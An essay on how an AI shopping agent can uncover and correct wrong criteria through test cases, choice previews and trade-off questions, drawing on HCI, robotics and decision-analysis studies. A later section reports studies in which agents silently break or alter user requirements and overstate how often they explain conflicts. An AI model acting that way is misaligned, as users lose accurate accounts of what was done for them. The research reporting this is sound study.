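APEL could calculate information gain because computers can run SQL, but many instructions to agents contain phrases, such as "inappropriate language", that no program can test exactly. A language model can still look for phrases that people might interpret differently and invent situations in which those interpretations lead to different results.

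*Botender* (Kuo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses test cases to help online communities find problems in their instructions for a bot. Members write in plain English when the bot should respond and what it should do. Botender detects phrases that are ambiguous, too narrow or likely to have unwanted effects on the community. It then writes a message that might expose the problem, has the bot reply, and checks whether the reply illustrates the problem. Members see the five most useful cases, vote on whether the bot responded well, and can rewrite the instructions. After each rewrite, Botender reruns saved cases so that members can see whether fixing one case has spoiled another.

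Kuo and colleagues asked 90 people to compare five of these cases with five ordinary test cases, without telling them which were which. Most thought Botender's set revealed more ways to improve the instructions. Average ratings for individual cases differed less: Botender's cases scored 4.1 against 3.5 for revealing improvements, and 3.9 against 3.2 for showing something people might disagree about. Several participants said the ordinary cases mostly showed the bot doing its job correctly, much as machine B would make the star-rating rule look good.

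Over five days, 31 members of six communities on Discord, a chat platform, used Botender. They attributed 59% of their edits to specific cases and 37% to general issues. Of the 800 cases they saved, 95% came from Botender, partly because members had to vote on at least one case before saving an edit, and voting on a case saved it. The study didn't measure whether the final instructions matched members' wishes better than instructions written without the cases, but it does show people changing a rule after seeing what it would do. One group became reluctant to approve a joke "gaslighting" bot after reading replies that dismissed people's feelings.

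An agent can also wait to ask until a doubtful case arises. In *DoubleAgents*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that organises seminars by email, following policies the organiser can edit. In their worked example, a speaker asks to present over Zoom and no policy mentions remote talks. The assistant stops and asks the organiser, who types "Zoom is allowed". It saves the answer as a new rule so it won't have to ask when another speaker makes the same request.

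Recognising that no policy applies is the difficult part. On 100 test scenarios, the detector was right 79% of the time with a bare prompt, 88% with examples, and 93% with examples and the current policies. Ten people then tried the assistant in simulations over two days, and one said that flagging issues was among its most important features because "it flags when it doesn't know". The same participant had begun to skim other parts of the display, so might well have overlooked a case the detector missed.

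This kind of detector finds gaps in the rules but can miss rules that are wrong. The star-rating rule applies to every machine with a rating, including A, so the agent would see nothing unusual and carry on. To expose a wrong proxy, the agent has to look for cases where its rule gives a clear answer but another reasonable rule would give a different one.

### When examples change the criteria

The calculation with Bayes' rule assumes that the user's meaning is fixed and that each answer is evidence of it. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found that judging examples can change people's criteria. They gave nine professionals a tool for building automatic checks on a language model's output. The model had to pick out well-known people and things from tweets, and the participants set criteria and marked its answers good or bad.

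People needed criteria to mark the answers, but marking also helped them work out their criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted the criteria they already had. For example, two participants had required every item to be a proper noun, but after seeing a range of answers they wanted to require only that most were.

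Criteria drift may be a process of discovery. One participant wanted no hashtags in the output, then noticed that the model sometimes turned "#Nike" into "Nike". The original criterion didn't settle whether that was acceptable, and the participant remarked that "it's hard to know until you see it". On this view, examples are valuable because they help people form a meaning for their criteria that they would stand by.

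It may also be a sign of instability. The two participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule might have realized they had been too strict, or they might have lowered their standards to suit the model's output. Shankar and colleagues suspect that more time wouldn't settle the criteria, because they depended partly on which outputs people happened to see. Similarly, a shopper might accept a mediocre machine after looking at three badly made ones, but reject it after looking at three excellent ones.

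Other research shows that judgements do shift when the thing judged stays the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that people rated unchanged AI systems more harshly over time, and attributes this to standards rising as other systems improved. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers to rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The two ratings agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. One person's score would have had to change by about 4.4 points out of 10 to clearly exceed the noise.

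Yet the weight the researchers gave to originality, clarity and other qualities in their overall ratings didn't change detectably between the two rounds. The analysis pooled all the participants, so individual changes could have cancelled out. Still, the result suggests that one verdict on one case is weak evidence, even from an expert, and that an agent should look for a pattern across several answers before rewriting a rule.

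Both explanations of criteria drift can be true of the same person. To tell them apart, an agent could ask about an early case again after a few others. If the user changes their answer and gives a reason, such as having learned that certificates can belong to a parent company, the agent should replace the old answer with the new one. If they change it and can't say why, the agent should treat both answers as uncertain. It should also let people revise earlier answers without embarrassment. One of Shankar and colleagues' participants twice marked an output as bad, without believing it was, just to be consistent with earlier marks.

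### When the right reading is missing

Bayes' rule can only move probability between readings already on the list. If the user thinks of a reliable machine as one that a local shop can repair, and the agent is considering only star ratings, repair rates and warranties, even perfect answers will lead to the wrong rule. In APEL's human study, none of the 16 candidates was correct for 12% of the questions.

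The list can be short even when a request is vague. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, gave language models programming tasks with deliberately ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions, and sampled ten programs for each. On one set of tasks, all ten programs behaved identically 50% to 73% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of flaw. In 23% to 55% of the tasks, the model had settled on a single wrong reading. Similarly, if an agent interprets "reliable" ten times and takes it to mean star ratings each time, it will find no disagreement and so have no case to show.

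Asking questions based on disagreements between a model's own programs only partly made up for ambiguous task descriptions. When a simulated user answered the questions, one model's success rate on the ambiguous tasks rose from 36% to 51%, compared with 76% with the original descriptions. Sometimes two wrong programs differed over a minor detail, and the model asked about that but missed the main misunderstanding. These were small Python tasks and the models are no longer the newest, so the rates may not carry over to a shopping agent.

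Several methods can lengthen the list. Mitsui has the model name the open questions before it writes any programs, so the method doesn't depend on disagreements turning up by chance. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the model propose new readings after each answer. The agent can also offer "neither" as an option and, if the user picks it, ask why.

The agent should also occasionally show a case on which all the readings agree. A machine with excellent stars, few repairs and a long warranty passes under all three, so its expected information gain is zero and the formula would never select it. But if the user rejects it, something is probably missing from the list. The agent can allow for this by giving "something else" a 10% probability and assuming that, under that reading, the user is equally likely to accept or reject any machine. If the user answers correctly 80% of the time, one such rejection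 raises "something else" to 22%. Rejections of two more machines that pass under all three readings raise it to 41% and then 63%. By then the agent should stop showing machines and ask what is wrong with the rejected ones, and the user can explain that nobody in town repairs that brand.

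## The case for previewing the agent's choices

A choice preview shows the user what the agent would buy now, and what it would buy if a criterion or an option changed. For the washing machine, the agent might write:

> I'm about to order machine A for 430 euros. It averages 4.6 stars, and 22% of these machines need a repair within five years. If I judged reliability by repair rate, with a limit of 10%, I'd order machine B for 520 euros.

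The user cares about the rule only because it determines which washing machine they get. Like a borderline case, a preview lets them judge machines instead of cut-offs. But the preview shows machines the agent would actually order, while the user can still freely change course.

A preview can also test the rule the agent actually applies, which a restatement can't. The earlier agent states the correct rule but buys the machine with the most stars under 550 euros. If it produces its preview with the same procedure it will use to buy, the preview will show machine A, which has a repair rate of 22%. The user or a few lines of code can then detect that this breaks the 10% limit.

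The value of a preview depends on the agent actually running the selection procedure. A language model can answer "What would you buy?" without selecting anything, in which case the user just gets another description of the rule.

### Running the selection again with one change

The procedure has five steps.

1. Save the list of options, with their prices and other attributes, and run the agent's selection procedure on it.
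2. Change one criterion, one threshold or one attribute of a product.
3. Run the same procedure again with everything else held constant.
4. Show the user the change only if it alters the winner.
5. Say how large the change had to be.

Researchers already do something similar to find out which documents matter to a search agent. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) describes deleting one document from a list of search results and replaying the agent's run from that point, with the earlier steps copied from the log. Any later difference must come from the deletion. A shopping agent could likewise remove one washing machine from its search results and replay its run to see what changes.

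Each row below makes one change to the original example, in which the agent buys the cheapest machine that meets its three criteria.

| Change | Winner | Does the user see it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | A | Yes, as the planned purchase |
| Judge reliability by repair rate, at most 10% | B | Yes |
| Require a certificate for the factory itself | B | Yes |
| Lower the rating threshold to 4.2 | A | No |
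| Raise the price limit to 650 euros | A | No |
| Raise A's price by 91 euros | B | Yes |

The second and third rows reveal both wrong proxies, but the agent has to show the two rows together. Correcting either proxy is enough to make B the winner, and step 4 would then hide the other wrong proxy.

For the fifth step, the agent needs the smallest change that makes A lose. *Counterfactual Explainable Recommendation* (2021) sets this out as an optimisation problem for systems that recommend products. It looks for a change Δ to an item's attributes that removes the item from the top *K* recommendations while minimising

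‖Δ‖₂ + γ‖Δ‖₀

The first term measures the size of the change, the second counts how many attributes change, and γ sets the balance between them. With *K* = 1, the item only has to lose first place. Machine A loses it if its price rises by 91 euros or its rating falls by 0.4 stars. The formula can't compare these two changes unless euros and stars are on a common scale, so a shopping agent may do better to report them separately.

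The agent should find these figures by rerunning the selection, because language models are poor at guessing them. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven models make simple predictions, such as whether someone of a given age and education earned more than $50,000. They then asked each model for a change that would reverse its prediction. On the income task, 97% of the suggested changes worked, though they were usually much larger than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, only 36% of the suggestions reversed the prediction.

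Rerunning the agent's selection is affordable for a large purchase. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) describes a system that investigates a model's odd behaviour by editing the prompt and collecting 30 new responses after each edit. In one case, renaming two parameters in a piece of code reduced the model's misdescriptions of it from 26 of 30 responses to one of 30. A full investigation of 5 to 15 such experiments cost one or two dollars, or less than a tenth of that with cheaper models. If ordinary code makes the selection, reruns cost almost nothing.

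### A change that makes no difference today

Machine A still wins if the rating threshold is lowered to 4.2, so a user who asks about that change may conclude that the threshold is harmless. But that result depends on what is on sale. The lower threshold admits machine C, which loses to A because it costs 115 euros more.

If A and B sell out, an agent with a threshold of 4.3 finds nothing to buy, while one with a threshold of 4.2 buys C. The threshold also matters if the shop cuts C's price to 420 euros, because the stricter agent still buys A while the other buys C. If the agent tells the user that a test did not change its choice, it should add "with the machines on sale today".

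An agent that will reuse the rule can look ahead by removing the winner and running the tests again. Here, once the agent removes A, B wins under either threshold. The thresholds lead to different winners only after the agent removes B as well.

### Three kinds of preview

The simplest preview names the chosen item, such as "Machine A, 430 euros, 4.6 stars." This lets the user catch obvious errors, such as a tumble dryer chosen instead of a washing machine, but a machine with good reviews and a low price gives the user no reason to object. Adding the repair rate helps, though an agent that relies on star ratings may not include it.

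A second kind of preview adds the runner-up and the reason it lost: "B came second because it costs 90 euros more. Its repair rate is 9%, and A's is 22%." The user can then compare A with B. The reason has to come from the selection itself, since a model could easily invent a more flattering one. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, makes the related recommendation that a system should ask for a missing fact, show a tie or leave the decision to a person if the evidence doesn't clearly separate the candidates. But a runner-up has passed the same criteria as the winner, so this preview omits C, which the rule excluded before the agent compared prices.

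The third kind shows choices under altered criteria, as in the message at the start of this section. This shows which criterion is responsible for a choice, so the user knows what to correct. In a study of *Foresee* (2026), a system that previews the steps of a procedure and the consequences of mistakes, one participant saw a consequence but didn't recognise how it related to their own problem. The participant wanted to know what to change, such as a particular value or selection. But as with distinguishing cases, the agent can only try alterations it has thought of.

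### How robotics researchers formalised the idea

Much of the theory comes from robotics, where people need to predict what a machine will do in situations they haven't seen it handle. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, studied a simulated self-driving car that chose its path by a weighted sum of features, including its distance from other cars, its changes of speed and its progress towards a goal. A passenger who watches the car can work out roughly how it weighs them. This reverses the roles in APEL, because the person now updates their beliefs about the machine. If θ* stands for the car's true weights, the method looks for driving situations *E*₁, …, *Eₙ* that maximise

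*P*(θ* | the car's behaviour in *E*₁, …, *Eₙ*)

Merging into a lane with another car in it is a much more informative example than an empty road, where cautious and aggressive cars both drive straight on.

A perfect reasoner could identify the weights from a single well-chosen example, but people can't judge a path that precisely. Huang and colleagues tried several models of a less exact observer and tested the resulting examples on 161 people, who had to pick the car's path from four options in new situations. The best model assumed that people rule out a set of weights only if it would have produced a visibly different path. Its examples taught people more than the single example chosen for a perfect reasoner. They beat a random selection only after the researchers made sure that every type of manoeuvre appeared, and even then the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

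Showing more examples didn't help in itself. People who had seen only one of two possible manoeuvres, such as merging in front of another car but never behind it, predicted the car's behaviour worse than people who had seen neither, and they tended to assume that it always did the same thing. A shopper who sees an agent choose the cheaper machine twice could make the same mistake, so a preview of a standing rule should include a case in which the agent would pay more.

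Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, asked which situations deserve a person's attention. They proposed showing critical states, in which the choice of action matters a great deal. Let *Q(s, a)* be the reward a robot expects in the long run if it takes action *a* in state *s*. The state is critical if

maxₐ *Q(s, a)* − meanₐ *Q(s, a)* > *t*

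for some threshold *t*. In other words, the best action is much better than an average one.

In the main study, 60 people considered two driving programs, one of which had trained for longer and could handle some traffic situations that the other couldn't. Each person saw either ten critical states for each program, a one-minute drive, or a set of random states. Only those who saw critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse program than from the better one. Their trust ratings also favored the better program, but not significantly. In an earlier study of 72 people with the video game Pong, participants lost trust in a program when they saw it make a wrong move in a critical state, but not measurably when a critical state was missing from the set. Previews and restatements seem to share this weakness, since both require the user to notice an omission.

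The third piece of work is about proof. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, wanted a kind of driving test, a short set of questions that any robot could take and that only robots with the right values would pass. They count a robot as aligned to within ε if, in every state *s*,

*V\*(s)* − *V^π(s)* ≤ ε

Here *V\*(s)* is the value, by the human's standards, of acting as well as possible from state *s* onwards, and *V^π(s)* is the value of letting the robot act from there. One result is that a preview can't verify exact alignment if the tester sees only the robot's actions, because the robot might act differently the next time it meets the same situation.

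Verification becomes possible under stronger assumptions, namely that the robot reliably maximises a weighted sum of features it shares with the human, and that the tester can ask which of two outcomes the robot prefers. Each answer rules out some weights. Suppose the user and the agent both weigh price against repair rate, and the user prefers B to both A and C. Choosing B over A means paying 90 euros to lower the repair rate by 13 percentage points, so a point is worth more than 90/13, or about 6.90 euros, to the user. Choosing B over C means refusing to pay 25 euros more to lower the rate by another three points, so a point is worth less than about 8.30 euros. An agent that gives the same two answers must have a weight in the same range, and it will buy B.

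If B sells out, those answers no longer determine the choice between A and C. C costs 115 euros more than A and has a repair rate 16 points lower, so the choice depends on whether each point is worth more than about 7.20 euros. The user and the agent could disagree about that even if they agreed on everything in the test.

In a driving simulation with a simulated human, one of Brown and colleagues' tests needed only six questions to classify every robot correctly. A pilot with real people's preferences produced a test that was 72% accurate. Brown and colleagues also proved that two tests can be enough for an unlimited range of environments if the tester can design the test environments and see everything the robot would do in them. Shoppers don't have that access, but the proof suggests that a designer can learn a lot from choices no shop currently offers.

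### Recent studies with choosing agents

Few studies have tested previews with agents that choose things for people. The largest, *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), compared ways of revising a request before an agent plans a trip. In one version, the agent asked about the traveller's preferences. In another, it showed plans outside the stated request, one at a time, and revised the criteria after each reaction. The comparison used 88 travel requests, with the same model and feedback limit for each version.

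Showing plans worked better than asking questions. The revised criteria scored 15.0 out of 100, compared with 5.3 for asking, on a measure of how well they let in acceptable plans and kept out unacceptable ones. The agent then found an acceptable plan for 35% of the requests, compared with 22%. But the same model did about as well when it was free to choose its own mix of questions, checks and plans, finding one for 31% to 36%. The travellers were simulated, with fixed preferences, although in a check with 20 people, individual choices matched the simulation 76% of the time. The plans tested the limits of the request and weren't previews of what the agent was about to book, so the study supports showing concrete options more than it supports this particular procedure.

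*AlterAtlas* (Huang, Du and Zhang, 2026) previews what would happen after the choice. The system plans a day's walk around a city and simulates how each traveller would feel along the way, including when they would get tired or hungry. Eleven people planned one trip with it and another with their usual tools. On a seven-point scale, they rated their understanding of what to expect at 6.7 with the simulations and 4.3 without. One participant realised that a small restaurant could be dangerous for a friend with allergies. Another saw that the system had exaggerated their mother's back trouble and said that "sometimes you have to see things to know the model diverged". A preview should expose this kind of error, in which a wrong assumption about the user becomes visible through its effect on the plan.

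Two local experts also compared 51 plans before and after the system revised them in response to its simulations. They rated the revised plans as a slightly better match for the travellers (8.3 out of 10, up from 7.8). Four of the eleven participants later made their trips and found the predictions useful. However, the system took about three minutes per plan. The user study also compared all of *AlterAtlas* with people's own methods, so other parts of the system may account for some of the benefit.

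Related work covers other parts of the procedure. *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) describes a hiring prototype in which recruiters can switch ranking methods and see a different set of candidates. In *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), 16 users of coding agents watched replays of their own sessions with other agents in place of the original, and 12 learned that a smaller, cheaper model would have been enough. *SimGym* (2026) sends simulated shoppers through online stores to help shops test their designs. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) uses edited purchase scenarios to learn how far an agent may go without asking. None of these studies changed one criterion in a buyer's own agent and measured whether the buyer then caught a wrong rule.

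### Objections and replies

A preview depends on today's catalogue, so it can hide a misreading of the user's criteria, as the two thresholds for star ratings show. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their measure, since a condition that happens to sort one set of options correctly scores as well as the user's real trade-off. This hardly matters for a single purchase, because the agent will buy from today's catalogue. For a standing rule, the agent can preview altered catalogues, with the winner sold out or a rejected machine at a lower price. These should stay close to real listings. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) used models' behaviour in invented scenarios to predict their behaviour in established tests, and the correlation was only 0.14. The tests covered such things as flattery and rule-breaking, so the figure may not apply to shopping, but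 it is a reason to edit a real product page instead of making one up.

An attractive product may also distract the user from the rule. Someone who sees a photograph of a smart washing machine at a good price may approve it without considering how the agent found it. The agent can leave out the photograph and put the deciding facts next to each product. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports that people who had to divide their attention between an agent's written plan and its live actions became less aware of manipulative designs on the page. If the rule and the product are in separate panels, many users will probably look at the product instead of the rule.

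The preview may also differ from what the agent later does. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict their own behaviour from a description of the situation, the correlation with what they did was 0.04, rising to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions. This is a strong argument against letting a model write its preview without running the selection, but running it doesn't remove the problem entirely. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) analysed 8,000 runs and found that all four models tested varied their steps on identical inputs. Different steps can end in the same purchase, but choices vary too. In *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026), applicants chosen only by a pair of negotiating agents were less likely to be chosen again in fresh runs than applicants whom a simpler procedure had also chosen.

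If a model makes the selection, its choice can vary between runs, so the agent should run each preview several times. Suppose it picks A in eight runs out of ten. If a change lowers that to seven, the drop could be chance, but a drop to one probably isn't. Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as changing a behaviour only if it shifts the rate by at least 50 percentage points. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that a product's position and labels can sway an agent, so the runs should also use the page the agent will buy from. For a single purchase, it is simpler to order exactly the item in the preview without selecting again.

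Live prices limit that remedy. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) includes a test scenario in which an agent spends ten days helping someone buy a monitor, checking stock and dealing with a changed listing. In one version the user wants to approve the order, and in another the user lets the agent make a specified £160 purchase alone. An approval tied to a price needs a rule for what happens when the price changes, and the fifth step of the preview can supply one. If nothing else changes, A remains the agent's choice until it costs more than 520 euros. The agent can run the selection again just before paying and go back to the user if its choice has changed or the price has risen by more than they agreed. If A went up to 525 euros overnight, the new preview would show B. The user would be happy with B, but the agent would still be judging reliability by star ratings.

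## The case for putting trade-offs to the user

Suppose the user has corrected both of the agent's wrong proxies. The agent now judges reliability by repair rate and accepts only certificates held by the factory. It still has a decision to make, because the more reliable machines cost more. Decision analysts, who study choices with several objectives, would call the list of criteria incomplete until it includes exchange rates. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as how much someone must gain on one objective to make up for doing worse on another. A trade-off notice asks the user for one:

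> Machine A costs 430 euros, and 22% need a repair within five years. Machine B costs 90 euros more, and 9% need a repair in that time. Is the lower risk worth 90 euros to you?

An agent that doesn't ask the user how to trade price against repair rate still makes that trade-off itself, and it may do so in a way few people would. For example, if it picks the cheapest option with a repair rate of at most 10%, it would pay anything up to the price limit to get from 11% to 10%, but nothing extra to get from 9% to 6%.

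### Dominance and the additive value model

The agent needs no exchange rate when one option dominates another, meaning it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. If the shop added a machine at 560 euros with a 9% repair rate, the agent could discard it without asking, because B has the same repair rate and costs less. But none of the original four machines dominates another on price and repair rate, and extra criteria make dominance rarer. Bhattacharjya and Kephart (2014), in *Bayesian Interactive Decision Support for Multi-Attribute Problems with Even Swaps*, show that the chance of one randomly generated option dominating another falls exponentially with the number of criteria.

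For the remaining options, analysts often use an additive value model:

*v(x)* = Σ *wᵢ vᵢ(xᵢ)*

Each *vᵢ* turns one attribute of option *x*, such as its price, into a score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The weights *wᵢ* add up to 1, and the best option is the one with the highest total. The model assumes that the user's trade-off between any two criteria doesn't depend on the others, which isn't always true. For example, someone might pay a lot to avoid repairs on a machine with a short warranty but very little on one with a ten-year warranty.

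### Why "twice as important" doesn't settle the choice

A user might tell the agent that reliability matters twice as much as price. That sounds like a pair of weights, two-thirds and one-third, but it has no definite meaning until somebody says what the scores of 0 and 1 stand for. If *Rₚ* is the range of prices on the scale and *Rᵣ* the range of repair rates, then avoiding one percentage point of repair risk is worth

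*k* = (*wᵣ* / *wₚ*) × (*Rₚ* / *Rᵣ*) euros.

With the weights fixed at two to one, the ranges alone can make any of the four machines win.

| Where the ranges come from | Prices (euros) | Repair rates | *k* (euros per point) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four machines on sale | 430–610 | 5–22% | 21.20 | C |
| Repair scale stretched to 50% | 430–610 | 0–50% | 7.20 | B |
| Repair scale stretched to 100% | 430–610 | 0–100% | 3.60 | A |
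| Shop adds a machine at 1,500 euros with a 5% repair rate | 430–1,500 | 5–22% | 125.90 | D |

The 1,500-euro machine is a worse choice than D, which has the same repair rate and costs 890 euros less. Yet adding it to the comparison changes the winner from C to D, because it widens the price scale, so each euro counts for less.

Swing weighting avoids this because the agent asks about the ranges directly. It describes an imaginary machine with the highest price on sale, 610 euros, and the highest repair rate, 22%. It then asks whether the user would first lower the price to 430 euros or the repair rate to 5%. Suppose the user picks the price and gives that improvement 100 points and the other 70. Then *k* is 0.7 × 180/17, or about 7.40 euros, and B wins. The British government's guidance on comparing policy options, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic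 cases*, treats swing weighting as the critical element of the method.

### What each step up in reliability costs

With only two criteria, the agent can skip the weights and work in euros. We can set the certificate aside for now and treat the limits of 550 euros and 10% as preferences that the user might relax.

| Step | Extra price (euros) | Percentage points of repair risk avoided | Euros per point |
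|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 90 | 13 | 6.92 |
| B to C | 25 | 3 | 8.33 |
| C to D | 65 | 1 | 65.00 |

The best option depends on how much the user would pay to lower the risk by one point: A below 6.92 euros, B between 6.92 and 8.33 euros, C between 8.33 and 65 euros, and D above 65 euros.

B beats A exactly when 13*k* is more than 90. The agent can check this without asking for *k* by asking the user one question: would you pay 90 euros more to lower the chance of a repair within five years from 22% to 9%? If the user says no, the agent can buy A, since C and D cost even more per point relative to A. If the user says yes, the agent can ask whether lowering the chance by another three points is worth 25 euros more.

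B is the best choice only within a range 1.41 euros wide, which casts some doubt on the user's rule of buying the cheapest machine that passes. Anyone who would pay 10 euros a point would prefer C.

If the certificate is made a requirement again, A and D are ruled out, the question about 90 euros no longer arises, and only the choice between B and C remains. The cost of the requirement depends on the user. Someone who values a point at 5 euros would otherwise have bought A. They now pay 90 euros more for B and get 65 euros' worth of extra reliability, so the requirement costs them 25 euros. It costs nothing to someone who values a point at 10 euros, because they would have bought C anyway. An agent would therefore mislead both users if it told them that the certificate adds 90 euros.

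### Even swaps

Users who struggle to say in numbers how important each criterion is can compare the options directly. *Even swaps* (Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa, 1998) suggests altering one option on paper until it matches another on some criterion, then checking whether one option dominates the other.

Here the agent would ask what price increase would exactly cancel out the benefit of cutting A's repair rate from 22% to 9%. Suppose the user answers 100 euros. To them, A is then as good as an imaginary machine that costs 530 euros and has a 9% repair rate. B has the same repair rate and costs 520 euros, so it dominates the imaginary machine, and the agent can drop A. The agent then asks the same question about cutting B's repair rate to 6%. If the answer is 20 euros, the imaginary version of B costs 540 euros and dominates C, which costs 545.

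The method is more useful when there are many criteria, because each swap can remove one from the comparison. In an example from Bhattacharjya and Kephart, a manager has narrowed four job candidates down to Alice, with six years' experience, and Chris, with two. They communicate equally well and Alice has better references, but Chris scores a point higher on technical skills. The manager decides that one year of Alice's experience is worth that point. After the swap, Alice matches or beats Chris on every criterion and gets the job.

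Bhattacharjya and Kephart also built a system that chooses which comparison to put to the user. It starts with probabilities for the user's possible weights and works out how likely the user is to prefer *x* to *y*:

*P*(Σ *wᵢ* [*vᵢ(xᵢ)* − *vᵢ(yᵢ)*] ≥ 0)

If the probability is high enough, the system asks the user to confirm that *x* is better, which takes less thought than a swap. In computer experiments, learning from the answers reduced the number and complexity of the questions. An earlier paper, *A Preference Programming Approach to Make the Even Swaps Method Even Easier* (Mustajoki and Hämäläinen, 2005), similarly used ranges of possible weights to spot options that could be dropped.

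### When a notice is worth sending

An agent that reported every trade-off would soon exhaust the user's patience. Three situations justify a notice.

**No option meets every criterion.** If B and C sell out, neither A nor D meets the user's requirements. The agent has to go back to the user, because relaxing a requirement means deciding how much the user cares about it. *AWARE-US* (2026) tests agents on requests like this and notes that earlier work mostly treated an ambiguous request as one with missing information. In one group of 41 cases, dropping one particular constraint would make the request possible. Even then the agent should ask, since that constraint could be the one the user least wants to lose. The simulated shoppers in *AcCoRD* have a fallback ready when the agent can't find what they want, but a real shopper may have to think of one.

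**The best option changes within the plausible range of weights.** If the agent is confident that the user would pay between 10 and 40 euros per point, C is best throughout that range and the agent doesn't need to ask. If the range is 5 to 20 euros, A, B or C could be best. The agent should also check how much a mistake would cost. If it buys C without asking, a user who values a point at 7 euros would have been only 4 euros better off with B, but a user who values a point at 5 euros would have been 35 euros better off with A. So asking about A is probably worthwhile, while the choice between B and C may not justify an interruption.

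**A hard limit excludes a much better option.** Suppose a fifth machine, E, has a certified factory and a 2% repair rate, and costs 560 euros, which is 10 euros over the price limit. E costs 40 euros more than B and its repair rate is seven percentage points lower, which works out to 5.71 euros per point. Anyone willing to pay the extra for B over A should therefore want E as well. D isn't worth raising with the user in the same way, because it is 60 euros over the limit and improves on C by only one point.

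The user's answer about E can become part of the rule. Zhang and colleagues gave their trip-planning agents a method called trade-off probing, in which the agent shows the user two plans that both break a limit. The plans are as alike as possible, except that only one offers something in return. If the user accepts that plan and rejects the other, the agent keeps the limit and adds an exception. For the washing machine, the rule might become "at most 550 euros, or at most 560 if the repair rate is 2% or lower". The agent's instructions forbid it to relax a limit further than the user has accepted.

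A notice of a trade-off should name the actual machines and amounts. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026), on agents that help people with planning problems, says that decision-makers often discover which trade-offs they accept only after seeing a concrete proposal. "There is a tension between price and reliability" gives them no proposal to react to. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) sets a stricter standard for customer-service agents, which should include the amounts, the timing and anything irreversible when they disclose financial consequences.

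### Agents often settle conflicts silently

Tests suggest that developers can't count on a language model to send these notices unprompted. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 86 everyday tasks with a simulated user. When requirements conflicted, the larger GPT and Claude models generally explained the problem and offered a workable alternative. Qwen's models, and especially Google's, more often broke or changed a requirement without making this clear. The researchers also asked 14 of the models what they typically do, and every answer was that they explain the conflict and offer an alternative. On average, those models did so only 42.8% of the time.

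Agents that act through software tools may disclose even less. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) describes 1,383 runs in which a user's remembered preferences conflicted with the instructions for a task. The agent stopped to ask in 5.9% of runs, mentioned the conflict in another 5.1% and disclosed nothing in 89%. When agents resolved the conflict by calling a tool, 98.8% of the calls came with no text. The paper attributes this to a response format that leaves no place for an explanation. An instruction meant to help agents resolve conflicts also made them less likely to mention them.

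A model can recognise a conflict without mentioning it. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and medium-sized models pairs of opposing roles with equal authority, such as risk-seeking and risk-averse. The models raised the conflict in 96% of answers when asked whether the roles were compatible, but half of their answers to ordinary tasks never mentioned it. About 45% of the task answers followed one role and dropped the other, and 35% of those that looked like compromises leaned to one side.

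None of these studies tested conflicts between price and reliability in a purchase, and newer models may do better. Still, the washing-machine agent doesn't need to rely on a model's default behavior. Ordinary code can calculate the euros per point, check for the three situations and fill in a notice. The developer can also require the model to complete a "conflicts" field before it places an order. But neither measure can determine how many euros a point is worth to the user. Saracay and colleagues found that five models scored highly at finding products when given the shopper's full preferences at the start, but all did worse when they had to learn them through conversation.

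### The answer depends on the question

The main objection is that people may not have an exchange rate for the agent to discover. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) described two road-safety programmes, one that would reduce annual deaths to 500 for $55 million and one that would reduce them to 570 for $12 million. About two-thirds of the people asked to choose took the first, which would save 70 more lives for another $43 million. Other participants were given the programmes with one cost missing and filled in the amount that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% gave a figure that implied a preference for the first programme. In a similar comparison of two job candidates, 65% chose the one with more technical knowledge, but only 34% favoured that candidate in the matching task.

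People give more weight to the most important attribute when they choose between options than when they match them, that is, adjust one to make it equal to the other. Psychologists call this the prominence effect. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* extends the finding to other tasks, using pairs of options that differ on attributes such as price and quality. Judgements of strength of preference resembled choices, judgements of monetary value resembled matching, and ratings fell in between. According to *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences*, the effect occurs because the main attribute counts for more when people are trying to tell options apart than when they are trying to make them equal.

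This is a problem for the agent because an even swap is a matching task, while the question about paying 90 euros more for B is a choice. A user who considers reliability more important than price could pick B in the choice but end up with A after the even swap.

Changing the units could have a similar effect. Paying 90 euros to lower the risk of a repair by 13 points sounds reasonable. If 100 buyers do it, they spend an extra 9,000 euros and 13 fewer of them need a repair. That is 692 euros for each buyer spared a repair, more than any of the four machines costs. Both descriptions are accurate, but a user who agreed to the first might well refuse the second.

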